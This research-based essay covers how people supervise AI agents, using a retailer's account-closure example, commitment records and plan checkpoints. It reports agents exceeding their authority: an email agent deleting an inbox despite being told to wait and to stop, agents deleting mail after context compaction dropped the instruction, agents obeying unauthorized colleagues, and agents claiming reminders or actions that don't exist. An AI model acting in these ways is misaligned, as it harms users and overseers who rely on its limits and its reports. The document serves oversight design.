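Lindley and colleagues describe shared understanding without claiming that an agent has a mind. They use "understands" to refer to the representations an agent maintains and the actions it produces. They distinguish the person's mental model, the machine's representations, and the observable compatibility of their actions. In this functional sense, a supervisor and an agent share a model of the task if each predicts the other well enough to coordinate. For example, the manager can predict which accounts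 the agent will select, and the agent can correctly say which accounts she would keep.

Baum and colleagues raise a serious problem with this view. The classic advice on delegation, which they take from the management writer Peter Drucker, is to set goals and constraints beforehand, leave the subordinate alone during the work and assess the result afterwards. This works because the subordinate is a competent person who has learned the aims of the profession through training and those of the company by working there. If the manager suspects a misunderstanding, she can ask "do you see why this matters?" and correct it. An agent has neither this training nor unspoken knowledge of the company, and a conversation is not guaranteed to change how it behaves afterwards.

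An employee who learns about the December customers in October will probably remember them the following year, and may also think of people who buy only garden furniture in spring. The agent may acknowledge the same correction but start its next run without it, unless somebody has stored it. Even if the agent keeps the correction, the manager cannot assume that it will apply the same reasoning to the spring customers.

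Some research on language models supports the objection. Lindley and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Shaikh and others, in which models generating turns of a conversation produced fewer of the clarifications and acknowledgements that people use to establish that they understand each other. The models seemed to proceed as if that understanding already existed. Other work they cite found that models can resolve an ambiguous phrase while missing a deeper disagreement about the task. People add to the problem by giving AI models little feedback, often of poor quality.

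Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026), in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, similarly warn that fluent interaction does not establish shared understanding. A model may plausibly describe what a person wants but fail to keep that description consistent or revise it when new evidence arrives. They propose combining the language model with a separate, structured record of the partner's beliefs and goals. The record would note whose belief each entry describes, what evidence supports it and whether it is still current.

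Kowalyshyn and Scheutz, in *LLMs and their Limited Theory of Mind*, tested how well language models infer what members of a team believe. They used six recorded dialogues in which one person searched a building while another, whose map was partly wrong, gave directions by audio. Three models (o3-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and a small version of Gemma) read the transcripts and noted each person's beliefs, goals and commitments after every utterance. Two students did the same from the transcripts alone. The researchers compared all the notes with a reference version the students had made with the help of video.

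The models added more beliefs than the students did that sounded plausible but had no support in the reference version. Each model recorded between 446 and 1,510 of these across the six dialogues, while the students recorded 233. The students recorded 958 contradictory beliefs, more than any model. These counts are rough, because a separate run of a language model compared the notes with the reference version, and each model judged its own notes. When the researchers checked one dialogue by hand, they confirmed only 52 per cent of the errors the judge had attributed to the students. The students may therefore have done better than their totals suggest.

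Newer models have replaced all three, and the dialogues depended on where people and boxes were, which is hard to follow from text alone. The test is therefore weak evidence of how often a current agent would misread a shop manager. But unsupported beliefs are the errors that matter in the account closures. An agent that infers the manager wants the smallest possible database has a plausible goal to work towards, though nobody stated it.

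The functional definition still describes what the supervisor and agent need, but the objection removes the usual reason for assuming that they have it. A manager can trust a colleague's judgment on a new case because the two share a background that extends well beyond the cases they have discussed. She has grounds to trust an agent's judgment only in the kinds of cases where someone has compared its choices with hers.

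### Predictability, direction and common ground

Partners also have to maintain their understanding as the work changes. Lindley and colleagues trace three requirements for this to 2004 research by Gary Klein and others on joint activity between people and machines.

The first is mutual predictability, because neither side can plan its actions without some idea of what the other will do. The manager schedules her check for the end of the first hour because she expects the agent to have closed about 100 accounts by then. The agent needs some reason to expect that she will want to review long-standing customers' accounts before it closes them.

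Directability means that one partner can change what the other is doing when conditions or priorities change. A stop button is a crude form of it. If the manager can also tell the agent to leave out everyone who ordered last December and continue with the rest, she can correct the run without abandoning it.

Common ground is the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that partners share and use to interpret each other. For example, "the usual customers" is clear only to people who have the same customers in mind. Partners lose common ground as circumstances change, so they have to notice when this happens and restore it. All of this depends on an agreement to work towards the same goal and to give warning before dropping out. People often leave that agreement unspoken, but with an agent, somebody has to turn it into explicit commitments.

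The requirements can conflict. An agent that changes its definition of "inactive" after every remark the manager makes is easy to direct but soon becomes hard to predict. The manager also needs to see enough of the work to know when to direct the agent. Lindley and colleagues note that a later design method by Johnson and others adds observability to predictability and directability for this reason.

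Many companies try to create common ground by giving the agent a shared folder of goals, definitions and past decisions. Lindley and colleagues argue that access to the same information does not give partners the same basis for action, because a document can stay unchanged while its meaning for the work changes. The retailer's folder might contain the line "inactive: no order in six months", which somebody wrote for a spring mailing to win back customers, where the worst result was an unnecessary email. In October the agent finds the line and uses it to close accounts, although nobody has checked whether the definition still applies.

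Lindley and colleagues describe the process as a cycle in which partners build an understanding, act on it, drift apart and have to rebuild it. They draw on earlier research, two studies of teams, and their own experience with a shared workspace for people and agents. One of the studies followed four members of a scientific team from March to June 2026. The team used written specifications and structured rounds of questions to make its use of agents more consistent, but these also helped the people understand each other. Lindley and colleagues call their cases illustrative and say that nobody has yet tested the framework prospectively. They also cite a 2026 study in which Gloaguen and others found that files of background information made agents more expensive to run and did not generally make them more successful.

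### Learning where the agent goes wrong

The most useful part of a supervisor's mental model is often knowing where the agent makes mistakes. Narayanan and Feigh credit Bansal and others (2019) with the idea that a person's model of an AI system can include its error boundary, which separates the cases the system handles correctly from those it gets wrong. A supervisor who knows this boundary can concentrate on the cases where the agent fails.

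Narayanan and Feigh tested the effect of such knowledge. They recruited 80 people online to place food and a generator in a city after a storm. Two simulated agents each made suggestions that were right half the time, and each summarised information about flooding and closed areas in a map. The agents' maps agreed for half the participants and conflicted for the other half. Within each half, the researchers told 20 people how the agents processed information and where they made mistakes, and told the other 20 nothing. Everyone then completed twelve tasks.

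When the agents agreed, the explanation made little difference to the scores. When they conflicted, the people who had no explanation scored higher on average. Narayanan and Feigh think the contradictory maps made these people wary, while the others began with an "illusion of understanding". But the informed group improved significantly over the twelve tasks, while the uninformed group's smaller improvement could have been due to chance. The informed participants also decided faster, looked up less information and, when the agents conflicted, reported less mental effort.

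They also accepted the agents' suggestions more often, which Narayanan and Feigh count as a benefit because it came without blind compliance. But the two groups did not differ in how well they chose when to agree, and the agents were wrong half the time, so the extra agreement probably went to good and bad suggestions about equally. If the retailer's manager received a description of her agent's weaknesses, she might work faster and feel more at ease without catching more wrong closures.

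It is uncertain how far this carries over to a language-model agent. The researchers fixed the simulated agents' errors in advance, whereas an agent that writes its own queries can start to fail in new ways. The sessions lasted less than an hour, and bad decisions harmed nobody. Participants whose agents conflicted could also find the correct map by comparing the two. Narayanan and Feigh warn that the uninformed group's good scores may not recur where people lack the information to make up for an agent's errors. The retailer's manager also lacks that information in October.

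A supervisor's knowledge of an agent also applies only to the version she has worked with. Suppose she has learned over several months that the agent handles dates correctly but overlooks unspent gift cards, so she checks only the accounts with a gift card balance. Then the vendor replaces the underlying model. The new version notices gift cards but treats a returned order as if it had never been placed. It may make fewer mistakes overall, but more of them could get past her because she still checks only the accounts with a gift card balance.

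An update like this can happen overnight, but people adapt more slowly. Andrews and colleagues describe mental models as slow to change and report that researchers disagree about how they change. Some think they develop gradually, and others think they change in spurts, only when a new model is available to replace the old one. If the second group is right, a manager could see several odd closures after an update and explain each one away. The company can reduce this risk by requiring the vendor to give notice of updates and by keeping the old version in use until someone has tested the new one on familiar cases.

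### Explaining only the differences

An agent can try to close such gaps through a method called model reconciliation. As Mirsky and colleagues describe it, the system bases its explanation on the differences between its own model of the task and the person's. The result is shorter than an explanation of everything the agent does, which few managers would read.

Suppose the agent's model of the account closures contains three statements: the company can reopen a closed account, the tool closes at most 100 accounts an hour, and an account is inactive after six months without an order. The agent also needs an estimate of what the manager believes. If that estimate contains the same first two statements but gives 24 months for the third, the agent explains only the difference: "I am treating accounts as inactive after six months, not 24." The manager can correct that sentence at once, but she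 might have overlooked it in a two-page plan.

The method's weak point is the agent's estimate of the manager's understanding. If the agent wrongly assumes that she also uses the six-month definition, the comparison finds no difference and the agent explains nothing. The method therefore helps least when the agent is completely unaware of the misunderstanding. A structured record of what she has said, like the one Mirsky and colleagues propose, would help because it could show that she never gave a definition.

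Explaining a difference also doesn't settle whose view should change. The agent may be right, for example when it has found that the tool cannot reopen accounts after 30 days and the manager doesn't know this. But she is right about the December customers. Mirsky and colleagues want explanations that people can question and revise. The retailer needs them too, because a well-written defence of the six-month definition might persuade the manager to accept it instead of correcting it.

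### A test with ten situations

Neither side can be relied on to notice a gap, so before the run the manager can check for gaps by having each side predict the other's choices. She needs ten test accounts, a copy of the database and perhaps an hour.

1. The manager and a colleague from sales invent ten customers, most of them close to the line between active and inactive.
2. For each customer, the manager writes down whether she would close the account and what she expects the agent to do.
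3. Someone enters the ten customers in the copy, gives the agent its real instructions and records which accounts it closes.
4. In a separate run, the agent predicts the manager's choice for each customer.
5. The manager compares the answers, looks into the differences and changes the instructions.

Watching what the agent does in the copy is better than asking what it would do, since its answer may not match its behaviour. It should also see each customer only as the database shows them. A description such as "a loyal Christmas shopper" would give the answer away. The results might look like this:

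| Customer | Manager's choice | What she expects of the agent | Agent's choice | What the agent predicts of her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No order for five years | Close | Close | Close | Close |
| Ordered last week | Keep | Keep | Keep | Keep |
| Ordered in each of the last four Decembers, never otherwise | Keep | Keep | Close | Close |
| First and only order last December | Keep | Close | Close | Close |
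| Ordered every December until nearly three years ago | Close | Close | Close | Close |
| No order for three years, unspent gift card | Keep | Keep | Close | Keep |
| Opened the account two weeks ago, no order yet | Keep | Keep | Close | Close |
| Ordered last month and returned everything | Keep | Keep | Keep | Keep |
| Orders about once a year, most recently eight months ago | Keep | Close | Close | Close |
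| Ordered five months ago, has since asked by email to close the account | Close | Close | Keep | Keep |

The manager and the agent make the same choice for four of the ten customers. She predicts the agent's choice correctly six times, and it predicts hers correctly five times. She learns more from the individual rows than from these totals. She picked difficult customers on purpose, so the totals cannot be used to estimate how many of the 2,400 closures would be wrong.

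The supervisor disagrees with the agent about the customer who orders once a year, but she expected to, so she would have checked such accounts anyway. In the gift card case, the agent predicts that she would keep the account but closes it anyway. She could catch this case by instructing the agent to stop whenever its choice differs from the one it predicts for her. The three disagreements that neither side foresaw are the most dangerous, because no one would have thought to ask about them during the run. They concern the regular December customer, the new account and the emailed request.

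If the manager now defines "inactive" as no order in 24 months, the agent keeps everyone who bought last December and still closes the account of the person who stopped coming nearly three years ago. It agrees with her on seven of the ten customers. It still gets the gift card case wrong, as well as the new account, because a customer who joined two weeks ago has not ordered in 24 months either. Changing the definition can't fix the emailed request, because the agent cannot see the email. The manager has to give it access to such requests or handle them herself.

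The colleague from sales guards against mistakes that the manager and the agent share. If the manager had never heard of the Christmas trade, she and the agent would both close the regular December customer's account, and their agreement would look like a success. The colleague should therefore write down her own choices before she sees theirs. Past complaints and accounts that the company had to reopen are a further check because they show what customers really wanted.

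Andrews and colleagues point out that all such measurements are limited to what researchers think to ask. If nobody involved knows about seasonal customers, nobody will invent one for the test. Drawing ten accounts at random from the 2,400 would help a little, but there is about a 26 per cent chance that none would be seasonal. Andrews and colleagues also warn that a question can change the mental model it is meant to measure. The manager who has just thought about gift cards will look for them in her next review. That is welcome here, but it means the test describes her mental model as it was beforehand.

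The ten customers also become less useful once the manager has used them to improve the instructions. If the agent now handles all ten correctly, the instructions may simply fit those ten, so she needs new customers to find out whether the definition works more widely. The old ones are still useful after a model update. If the agent treats a familiar customer differently, she learns before it touches a real account that her picture of it is out of date.

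## Writing down what the agent has committed to

The test with ten customers gives the manager better instructions, but the agent still has to follow them throughout a 24-hour run. Suppose she adds three more instructions before it starts: close no account with an open invoice, ask before closing any batch of more than 50 accounts, and keep every closure reversible for 30 days. The agent says it will, and how she can use that reply depends on how she understands it.

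The agent's reply may only repeat the manager's instructions. An instruction expresses what she wants, whether or not the agent agrees to it. She could also use the reply to predict that the agent will probably ask before closing 80 accounts. If it doesn't ask, her prediction was wrong, but the agent hasn't broken a commitment. A commitment is an undertaking that one party gives to another, and breaking it is a failure even if the other party expected it.

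A commitment also stays in force until something specific ends it. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2026) draws on philosophers who hold that a promise gives its recipient the authority to demand that it be kept and the power to waive it. A colleague who isn't the recipient can't waive the promise by telling the agent not to bother asking, however senior he is.

### From intentions to promises

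The philosopher Michael Bratman did much to develop the idea that a commitment restricts later choices. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), he treats intentions as parts of plans. Someone who intends to catch an early train stops debating whether to go, works out when to get up and turns down a late dinner. An agent that intends to spare customers with open invoices should likewise reject any list of closures made without checking invoices. Zuppiroli, Longo and colleagues (2025), in *The Belief-Desire-Intention Ontology for modelling mental reality and agency*, describe how engineers built agent programs on this theory. In these programs, beliefs supply information, desires supply motives, and intentions lead directly to action.

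In *Intention Is Choice with Commitment* (1990), Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque used logic to describe how intentions persist. An agent's goal *p*, held for a reason *q*, is persistent if the agent keeps it until it believes that *p* is true, that *p* can never become true, or that *q* no longer holds. If *p* is "all inactive accounts are closed" and *q* is "the manager wants a smaller database", the agent may stop when it has closed them all, when the closing tool has permanently failed, or when the manager no longer wants a smaller database, but not just because another task looks easier.

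The definition depends on what the agent believes, which can be false. If the tool returns "success" without closing anything, the agent will drop the goal with the work undone. The agent may also be right but tell nobody. Suppose it discovers during the run that the company can't reopen closed accounts. Keeping closures reversible is now impossible, so the agent may drop that goal and carry on closing accounts. Cohen and Levesque's later work on teams addresses this case. When partners share a joint persistent goal, one who privately concludes that the goal is achieved, impossible or no longer called for must let the others know. The agent would have to tell the manager, who would presumably stop the run.

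Even with the joint version, the supervisor can't look up an agent's beliefs. Research on commitment therefore turned from an agent's persistence in its own intentions to what one agent owes another. *A mechanism for discovering semantic relationships among agent communication protocols* (2024) follows this social approach because such commitments are public and so can be verified objectively. The manager can compare "I will ask before any batch over 50" with the log without having to work out what the agent believed.

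### Three commitments in a standard form

The computer scientist Munindar Singh developed the social approach in the 1990s. In the notation that *Using Sub-Optimal Plan Detection to Identify Commitment Abandonment in Discrete Environments* (2019) uses, a commitment has four places: C(debtor, creditor, antecedent, consequent). The debtor commits to the creditor to bring about the consequent if the antecedent holds. The agent is the debtor in all three of the retailer's commitments:

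| Commitment | Creditor | Antecedent | Consequent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spare open invoices | Finance department | An account has an open invoice | The agent leaves the account open |
| Ask about large batches | Manager | The next batch contains more than 50 accounts | The agent asks and waits for an answer before closing any of them |
| Keep closures reversible | Manager | The agent closes an account | The company can reopen it for the next 30 days |

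Filling in the creditor settles whether the manager can waive the first commitment by herself, which her instructions left open. She can't, because the commitment protects the interests of the finance department, which needs the accounts to collect the money.

The second commitment can go through every step in Singh's account. The agent creates it by undertaking to ask, though it doesn't have to ask anything yet. When it puts together a batch of 80 accounts, the antecedent holds and the commitment becomes due. The agent discharges it by asking the manager and waiting for her answer. She could instead release the agent, for example by writing that it need not ask about customers who have ordered nothing for five years. The agent, as the debtor, can cancel the commitment, and might do so if the messaging tool fails and it can no longer ask. A debtor that could cancel freely would have committed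 itself to very little, so the company should decide beforehand what happens after a cancellation. Here it makes sense to stop the run.

*A mechanism for discovering semantic relationships among agent communication protocols* turns two of these steps into rules for software. A conditional commitment is replaced by an unconditional one when the creditor brings about the condition, and a commitment ends when the debtor brings about what it promised. These rules need some adjustment for the account closures. Whether the condition is met usually depends on the database or the agent's own work, not on the creditor. Also, no single action fulfils "close no account with an open invoice". The agent fulfils that commitment only by reaching the end of the run without closing such an account, and it can break the commitment at any moment before then.

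Writing out the antecedent also exposes a gap in the second commitment. An agent could close all 2,400 accounts in 48 batches of 50 without ever having to ask. If the manager wants the agent to check in roughly every 50 closures, the antecedent should be "more than 50 accounts since the manager's last approval".

### The normative agenda and its four failures

Some of what the manager cares about doesn't fit this form. The normative agenda of Baum and colleagues therefore includes values as well as rules, constraints and escalation conditions. Sparing open invoices is a constraint, keeping closures reversible is a rule, and asking about large batches is an escalation condition. The sentence about customers who return every December expresses a value, because no antecedent makes it due and no action discharges it.

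Values work through defaults and exceptions. In Baum and colleagues' example, an agent may decline unsolicited requests from the media, but not if the journalist is a long-standing collaborator. The retailer's agent may likewise close an account after 24 months without an order, but not if it finds an unspent gift card. Baum and colleagues argue that a more detailed permission still couldn't have anticipated every such fact. They therefore want the agenda to preserve the reasons behind each rule and mark the questions its author hasn't decided yet.

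The agenda commits the manager too. She can check the log against it afterwards, and other people can hold her to it where appropriate. If she wrote that the company values seasonal customers, she can't easily defend 300 closures by saying that the customers hadn't ordered since the previous winter.

Baum and colleagues distinguish four ways such an arrangement can fail. In a *specification* failure, the agenda is incomplete or wrong for the task. The 30-day period is an example. If the agent closes a seasonal customer's account on 15 October, the company can reopen it only until 14 November. A customer who comes back in December has lost the account, even though the agent kept its commitment exactly.

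A *translation* failure occurs when a correctly worded agenda doesn't reach the agent in a form that works. For instance, the manager may write "more than 50 accounts since my last approval", but the program that should count them restarts from zero at every call. A *compliance* failure occurs when the running system doesn't keep the agent's behaviour within the agenda, such as when the agent can see that an account has an open invoice and closes it anyway. Baum and colleagues consider this the failure that tests of running agents document most clearly.

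The last is a failure of *inspection*. The log may list the invoice status of every closed account, but nobody reads it. Or it may contain only a total, and then careful reading wouldn't help. Baum and colleagues blame the supervisor in the first case and the system's design in the second.

Any of the four causes can produce the same wrong closure, but their remedies have little in common. Repeating the invoice rule in capital letters might improve compliance, but it won't fix a counter that resets itself. The cause also affects who is responsible for the harm.

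### An instruction that disappeared during the run

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, lost control of OpenClaw, an agent that was sorting her email. *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the agent was running on a small computer in her home and deleted her inbox, although she had told it to ask for confirmation first. By her own account, reproduced on Willison's blog (2026), she had told it to suggest what to archive or delete and "don't action until I tell you to". A screenshot shows her telling it three times from her phone to stop while it continued to issue commands. She had to run to the computer to stop it.

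Yue blamed a process called compaction. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a run approaches this limit, the program that operates the agent usually has a model summarise the work so far and continues from the summary. Yue said that her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction and that the instruction to wait was lost in the process.

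The deletion is well documented, but the explanation of its cause is her own. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she had earlier removed every instruction she could find that told the agent to be proactive. She thought she might have missed one but said she hadn't figured it out. The extent of the loss is also uncertain. Goldman writes that the agent deleted the entire inbox, but one command in the screenshot was meant to spare recent messages and those on a list to keep.

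An experiment modelled on the case makes her explanation plausible. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent built on the open model gpt-oss-120b to suggest which emails to delete from an inbox, and not to act until told. They ran 100 sessions and compacted each one when it passed 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words). A scripted message then told the agent to continue but did not authorise any deletion. The agent deleted nothing before compaction, but afterwards it deleted emails without approval in 30 of the 100 sessions.

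The summary had omitted the instruction in 28 of those 30 sessions. Only 25 of the 100 summaries kept it, so the agent deleted emails in about 37 per cent of the sessions where the instruction was missing (28 of 75) and in 8 per cent of those where it was kept (2 of 25). In a separate condition, Wang and colleagues restated the instruction in the first message after compaction, and violations fell from 30 sessions to 13. The missing instruction therefore explains many of the violations, but an agent can still disobey an instruction that is in its context.

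The problem extends beyond one model and beyond email. Wang and colleagues inserted constraints into long conversations, records of tool use and research sessions, and the summarising methods they tested kept 17 per cent of them on average. Far more constraints survived in short contexts. In one setting, about 90 per cent survived at 10,000 tokens, and the share fell as the text grew longer.

In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) studied more capable models on programming tasks whose first message contained three rules against cheating. On average, about one rule was missing after the first compaction and about two after the tenth. These figures come from two tasks and count rules missing from the summaries, not rules the agents later broke. In real sessions between programmers and agents, compaction dropped instructions about how to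 work or what to leave alone roughly six times as often as descriptions of what to build.

Salle and colleagues attribute the difference to where the information is stored. An agent can reread its own files to find out how far it has got, but a rule in the first message exists only in the conversation. A summary of the account closures might read "closing inactive accounts, 640 done, 1,760 remaining". That is accurate and enough for the agent to carry on, but it omits the invoice rule. Someone watching the count go up would see nothing unusual in the next steps.

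The manager's test with ten customers is also too small to show whether an instruction might disappear, because ten accounts fit easily into the context window. Yue's agent had worked for weeks in a small test inbox before it failed in the real one. The manager needs at least one long run on the copy of the database, with several compactions and an account near the end of the list that has an open invoice.

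### Whether a language model can commit at all

Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, see the loss of an instruction in a summary as a sign of a deeper problem than a technical fault that better software might fix. They argue that we can attribute a plan or an intention to an agent only if we can distinguish the agent from its surroundings, we can recognise it later as the same agent, and it is reasonably consistent. Agents built on language models struggle to meet these conditions.

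One reason to write commitments down is that the model stores no record of its exchanges. Each call starts with only the text it receives, so the model can take an earlier commitment into account only if someone includes it in that text. The model also chooses its words partly at random, so the same request can produce different answers, and small changes in wording can alter the result. Everything the model receives about the world arrives as text, which may leave something out. If the agent promised at nine in the morning to ask about large batches, and a new call to the same model with different text closes the accounts at three in the afternoon, it is hard to say which call is the debtor, the party bound by the promise.

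Perrier and Bennett mention corporations, which overcome a similar difficulty. A corporation has no body or unified mind, but stable institutional practices such as the law give it an identity. A retailer remains bound by a contract with a supplier after the buyer who signed it has left, because the contract is on file and other people and courts treat it as the company's. The surrounding system could hold an agent's commitments in the same way. The debtor would then be the combination of model, program, stored record and database permissions, so it would not matter that the model forgets.

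They anticipate part of this reply, accepting that adding the history of earlier exchanges makes an agent's answers more consistent. But they argue that this apparent persistence depends on how somebody selects and summarises the history, and that the underlying model still varies at random and reacts to small changes in wording. The compaction experiments support their point about selecting and summarising. On the underlying model, Wang and colleagues found 13 violations after the instruction had been restated, which shows that an agent can break a commitment even when its wording is preserved.

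The reply succeeds where the system can enforce the commitment as well as store it. If the database blocks the closing of any account with an open invoice, that commitment holds through every compaction and change of model. But the model's promise then adds nothing, and the retailer is the more natural debtor. Where the system can only remind the model, as with the value placed on seasonal customers, Perrier and Bennett's doubt remains. The manager can count on the reminder arriving but has to test how often the agent acts on it.

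An agent may also promise something that nothing in its tools or setup can carry out. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) calls this an *empty commitment*. A chatbot that runs only when the user writes makes one when it says "I'll remind you tomorrow." The paper distinguishes this from two related faults: claiming to have set a reminder that doesn't exist, and promising to use an available reminder tool but never calling it.

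Models received 293 requests for a later action, such as a reminder or a call back, with different sets of tools. When the models had no tools and no information about their own setup, four open models of modest size produced one of these failures in 45.9 per cent of responses. The more advanced GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 4.4 per cent, mostly because it declined or asked a question instead, though it also judged the responses. All five models sometimes promised an action but didn't call the tool that could have carried it out.

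Telling the open models what they could and couldn't do once the conversation ended nearly halved their failures where no tool could help, but made no difference where they had a scheduling tool. A separate program removed more failures by checking each promise against the available tools and having the agents rewrite faulty replies. It also made the agents refuse some requests they could have carried out.

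The retailer's third commitment carries the same risk. The agent finishes its list within a day and may not run again for weeks, so it can't keep anything reversible for 30 days itself. The promise holds only if the database retains closed accounts for that long. Before accepting it, the manager should ask whoever runs the database whether it does, because the agent may say yes even if it doesn't.

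### Keeping a commitment record

The surrounding system needs a place to record the agent's commitments. In a report for the autonomous agents and multi-agent systems research community, Mirsky and colleagues, including Singh, propose that their structured record of a partner's beliefs and goals should also hold intentions and commitments. The language model would suggest entries based on what people say, and the record would show how certain each entry is and how it has changed. They also want the software that coordinates an agent's work to keep outstanding commitments alongside the state of the task.

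Suppose the manager has approved closing 80 accounts and the tool fails after 30. An ordinary program would pass the error message to the model and let it try something else. With a commitment record, the program can check that her approval covers only the 50 remaining named accounts, and it can notify her of the interruption. This proposal has not been tested. Mirsky and colleagues warn that someone still has to validate the language model's suggestions, because formal guarantees can fail when the model misinterprets what a person said.

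An entry in the record should contain the four parts of Singh's form and the current status. Zuppiroli and colleagues' scheme for storing an agent's intentions suggests some further fields: the goal that the entry serves, the justification for it, and the times at which it starts and ends. The second commitment might then look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Debtor and creditor | Closing agent, to the manager |
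| Antecedent | More than 50 accounts since her last approval |
| Consequent | Ask, and wait for her answer |
| Reason | She may recognise customers the agent has misjudged |
| In force | From the start of the run until its end |
| Status | Open |
| Last change | Created by the manager, 9.02 a.m. |

#### Where to store it

The record should be kept outside the conversation, so that no summary can drop an entry. It also has to be shown to the model again, since it has no effect if the agent never reads it. Wang and colleagues tested a tool that extracts constraints from the conversation, stores them separately and adds them to the text after each compaction. It preserved over 90 per cent of the constraints in all three of their controlled settings. When a model then had to choose between an action that respected the constraint and one that didn't, it chose correctly in 93 to 96 per cent of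 cases. A two-way choice is easier than a long run with real tools, so these figures probably overstate how well the method would work in practice.

#### Who may change it

Wei and colleagues tested what happens when other people interfere with an agent's promise. In a simulated company chat, the agent promised one person, the creditor, that it would do something once a condition held, such as booking a room when the agenda was final. Later somebody tried to cancel the request, and the researchers varied who spoke and how. Under their rule, only the creditor, somebody the creditor has named or somebody authorised by company policy can release the agent. The agent should ask the creditor about a second-hand report ("she told me she doesn't need it") and check a factual claim ("the room is closed on Friday").

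The six models made two opposite mistakes. Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, carried out the promise in 69 per cent of runs after the creditor had cancelled it. In the transcripts, it accepts the cancellation and then, a few turns later, acts as though there had been none. Larger models rarely did this, but they dropped the promise when told to by people who had no authority to cancel it. When the instruction came from a colleague of equal rank, GPT-6.1 Sol dropped the promise in 83 per cent of runs and Qwen3.8-27B in 89 per cent.

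A one-paragraph policy stating who may cancel a request largely corrected the larger models, which began to check with the creditor. It did little for the smaller ones, which had trouble keeping track of what had already happened. Without the policy, five of the six models also went ahead in at least 67 per cent of runs when a colleague told them to continue after the creditor had cancelled. So the retailer's manager can't assume that an agent she has stopped will stay stopped if someone from marketing tells it to continue.

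Wei and colleagues then let five of the models keep a ledger of their own promises, which the models saw again after every message. The researchers left out GPT-6.1 Sol because it never carried out a promise that the creditor had released. With the ledger, Qwen3.5-9B carried out released promises in 6 per cent of runs, down from 67 per cent, counting releases by the creditor or by a person she had named. But without the policy, in 42 to 85 per cent of the relevant runs, the models recorded a release by somebody who had no right to give one. They then acted on the false entry.

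GPT-6 Luna handled 83 per cent of cases correctly with both the ledger and the policy, compared with 49 per cent with the policy alone. The other four models improved by smaller amounts that could be due to chance. A correct record doesn't guarantee correct behaviour. Llama 3.1 8B recorded 97 per cent of the valid releases but still carried out the released promise in 24 per cent of runs.

An incomplete record can do harm. When given a list that named the creditor but didn't note that she had cancelled, three of the models carried out cancelled promises more often than with no list. The rate for Gemma 4 12B rose from 53 to 74 per cent because the model acted on a list that still showed the promise as open.

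All of this took place in scripted English conversations in which only the creditor answered questions. Mistakes also had different consequences than they would for the retailer. When an assistant wrongly drops a promise to book a room, the room goes unbooked. The retailer's three commitments restrict what the agent may do, so wrongly releasing one leads to closures. The agent should therefore be free to propose new entries but not to mark any entry as released. A program can mark the release after checking that the message came from the creditor's own login or from somebody she has named. But any member of staff who sees something wrong should be able to stop the run.

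#### What software can check

Software can enforce only exact terms, and most of the retailer's entries turn out to have one part that is exact and another that depends on what somebody meant or on what a fact implies about a customer:

| Entry | Software can | A person has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Spare open invoices | Look up the invoices before each closure | Whether a disputed invoice counts as open |
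| Ask after 50 closures | Count closures since the last approval | Whether "fine, carry on" approved this batch or answered another question |
| Reversible for 30 days | Reopen a sample and compare it with a saved copy | Whether an account without its loyalty points counts as restored |
| Value seasonal customers | Flag anyone who ordered in earlier Decembers | Whether a particular customer has left for good |

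Leaving the last column to the agent is risky. Baum and colleagues cite research by Kilov and others in which language models did well on moral cases that set out the relevant facts but struggled to pick out those facts from a mass of other detail. A customer database consists mostly of other detail, so an agent that can explain convincingly why seasonal customers matter may still fail to notice one. The flag in the middle column helps by bringing the relevant fact to the attention of whoever decides.

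The record may also need to change. Baum and colleagues require that a revision reach the running system reliably, and quickly enough to affect the work that the supervisor inspects next. Suppose the manager realises after ten days that 30 days is too short for the December customers and changes the entry to 90. The agent's next run will use the new figure, but the database will keep its old schedule for the accounts already closed, and will delete the first of them 20 days later unless someone changes that schedule too.

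## Agreeing on a plan and checking that the agent follows it

The retailer's commitments restrict the agent but don't specify how it will get from the manager's request to a list of closed accounts, so it also needs a plan. If the manager and the agent work out the plan together before the run, she can correct a wrong assumption before the agent acts on it. Afterwards she can compare the agent's actions with the plan, provided that the agent follows it or tells her before changing it.

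### Working out a plan together

The agent writes the first draft of the plan because it can do so in seconds and the draft shows how it has interpreted the request. For the account closures, it might propose to find the inactive accounts, close them, and report how many it closed. The manager then looks for words that the agent has interpreted without saying how. When she asks what "inactive" means, the agent answers that it will search for accounts with no order in the past six months.

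She could change the period to 24 months. But suppose the company also wants to close accounts that people abandoned recently. She keeps the six months and adds a step that takes seasonal customers off the list. She also adds the invoice check she has promised the finance department. Then she and the agent fix the checkpoints, where the agent has to stop and show her something before it continues. The plan now has six steps:

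1. Find every account with no order in the past six months.
2. Look up the remaining invoices in the live invoice system and take accounts with an open one off the list.
3. Take off every customer who ordered in any of the last three Decembers.
4. Show the manager 50 accounts drawn at random from the list, with their order histories, and wait for her approval.
5. Close the accounts on the list, asking again after every 50.
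6. Reopen five closed accounts as a test, compare them with a saved copy, and report the results.

Each step should leave something she can check, such as a count or a list. Step 3 should produce a list of about 300 customers, so if the agent skips that step, the list will be missing.

Finally, they agree on how the plan may change, since the agent will learn things during the run that neither of them knew beforehand. Before acting on a change, the agent declares the revision by stating which step it is changing, why, and what will replace it. If the change affects which accounts the agent closes, the agent also waits for the manager's answer.

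### Magentic-UI and Cocoa

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype that builds much of this procedure into software. The system can browse the web, run code and work with files. A lead agent called the Orchestrator directs several specialised agents and treats the user as another member of the team.

If a request is unclear, the Orchestrator first asks the user about it. It then shows the user a plan that gives each step a title, some details and the name of the agent that will carry it out. The user can edit the steps directly, ask for changes in a message or have the Orchestrator write a new plan. Nothing starts until the user accepts the plan. During the run, a progress bar shows how many steps are complete, and the Orchestrator keeps checking whether the plan still works. If it decides that the plan doesn't, it writes a new version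 and asks the user to approve it. The Orchestrator therefore declares a revision when it recognises that it needs one, but an agent that drifts from the plan without noticing won't declare the change.

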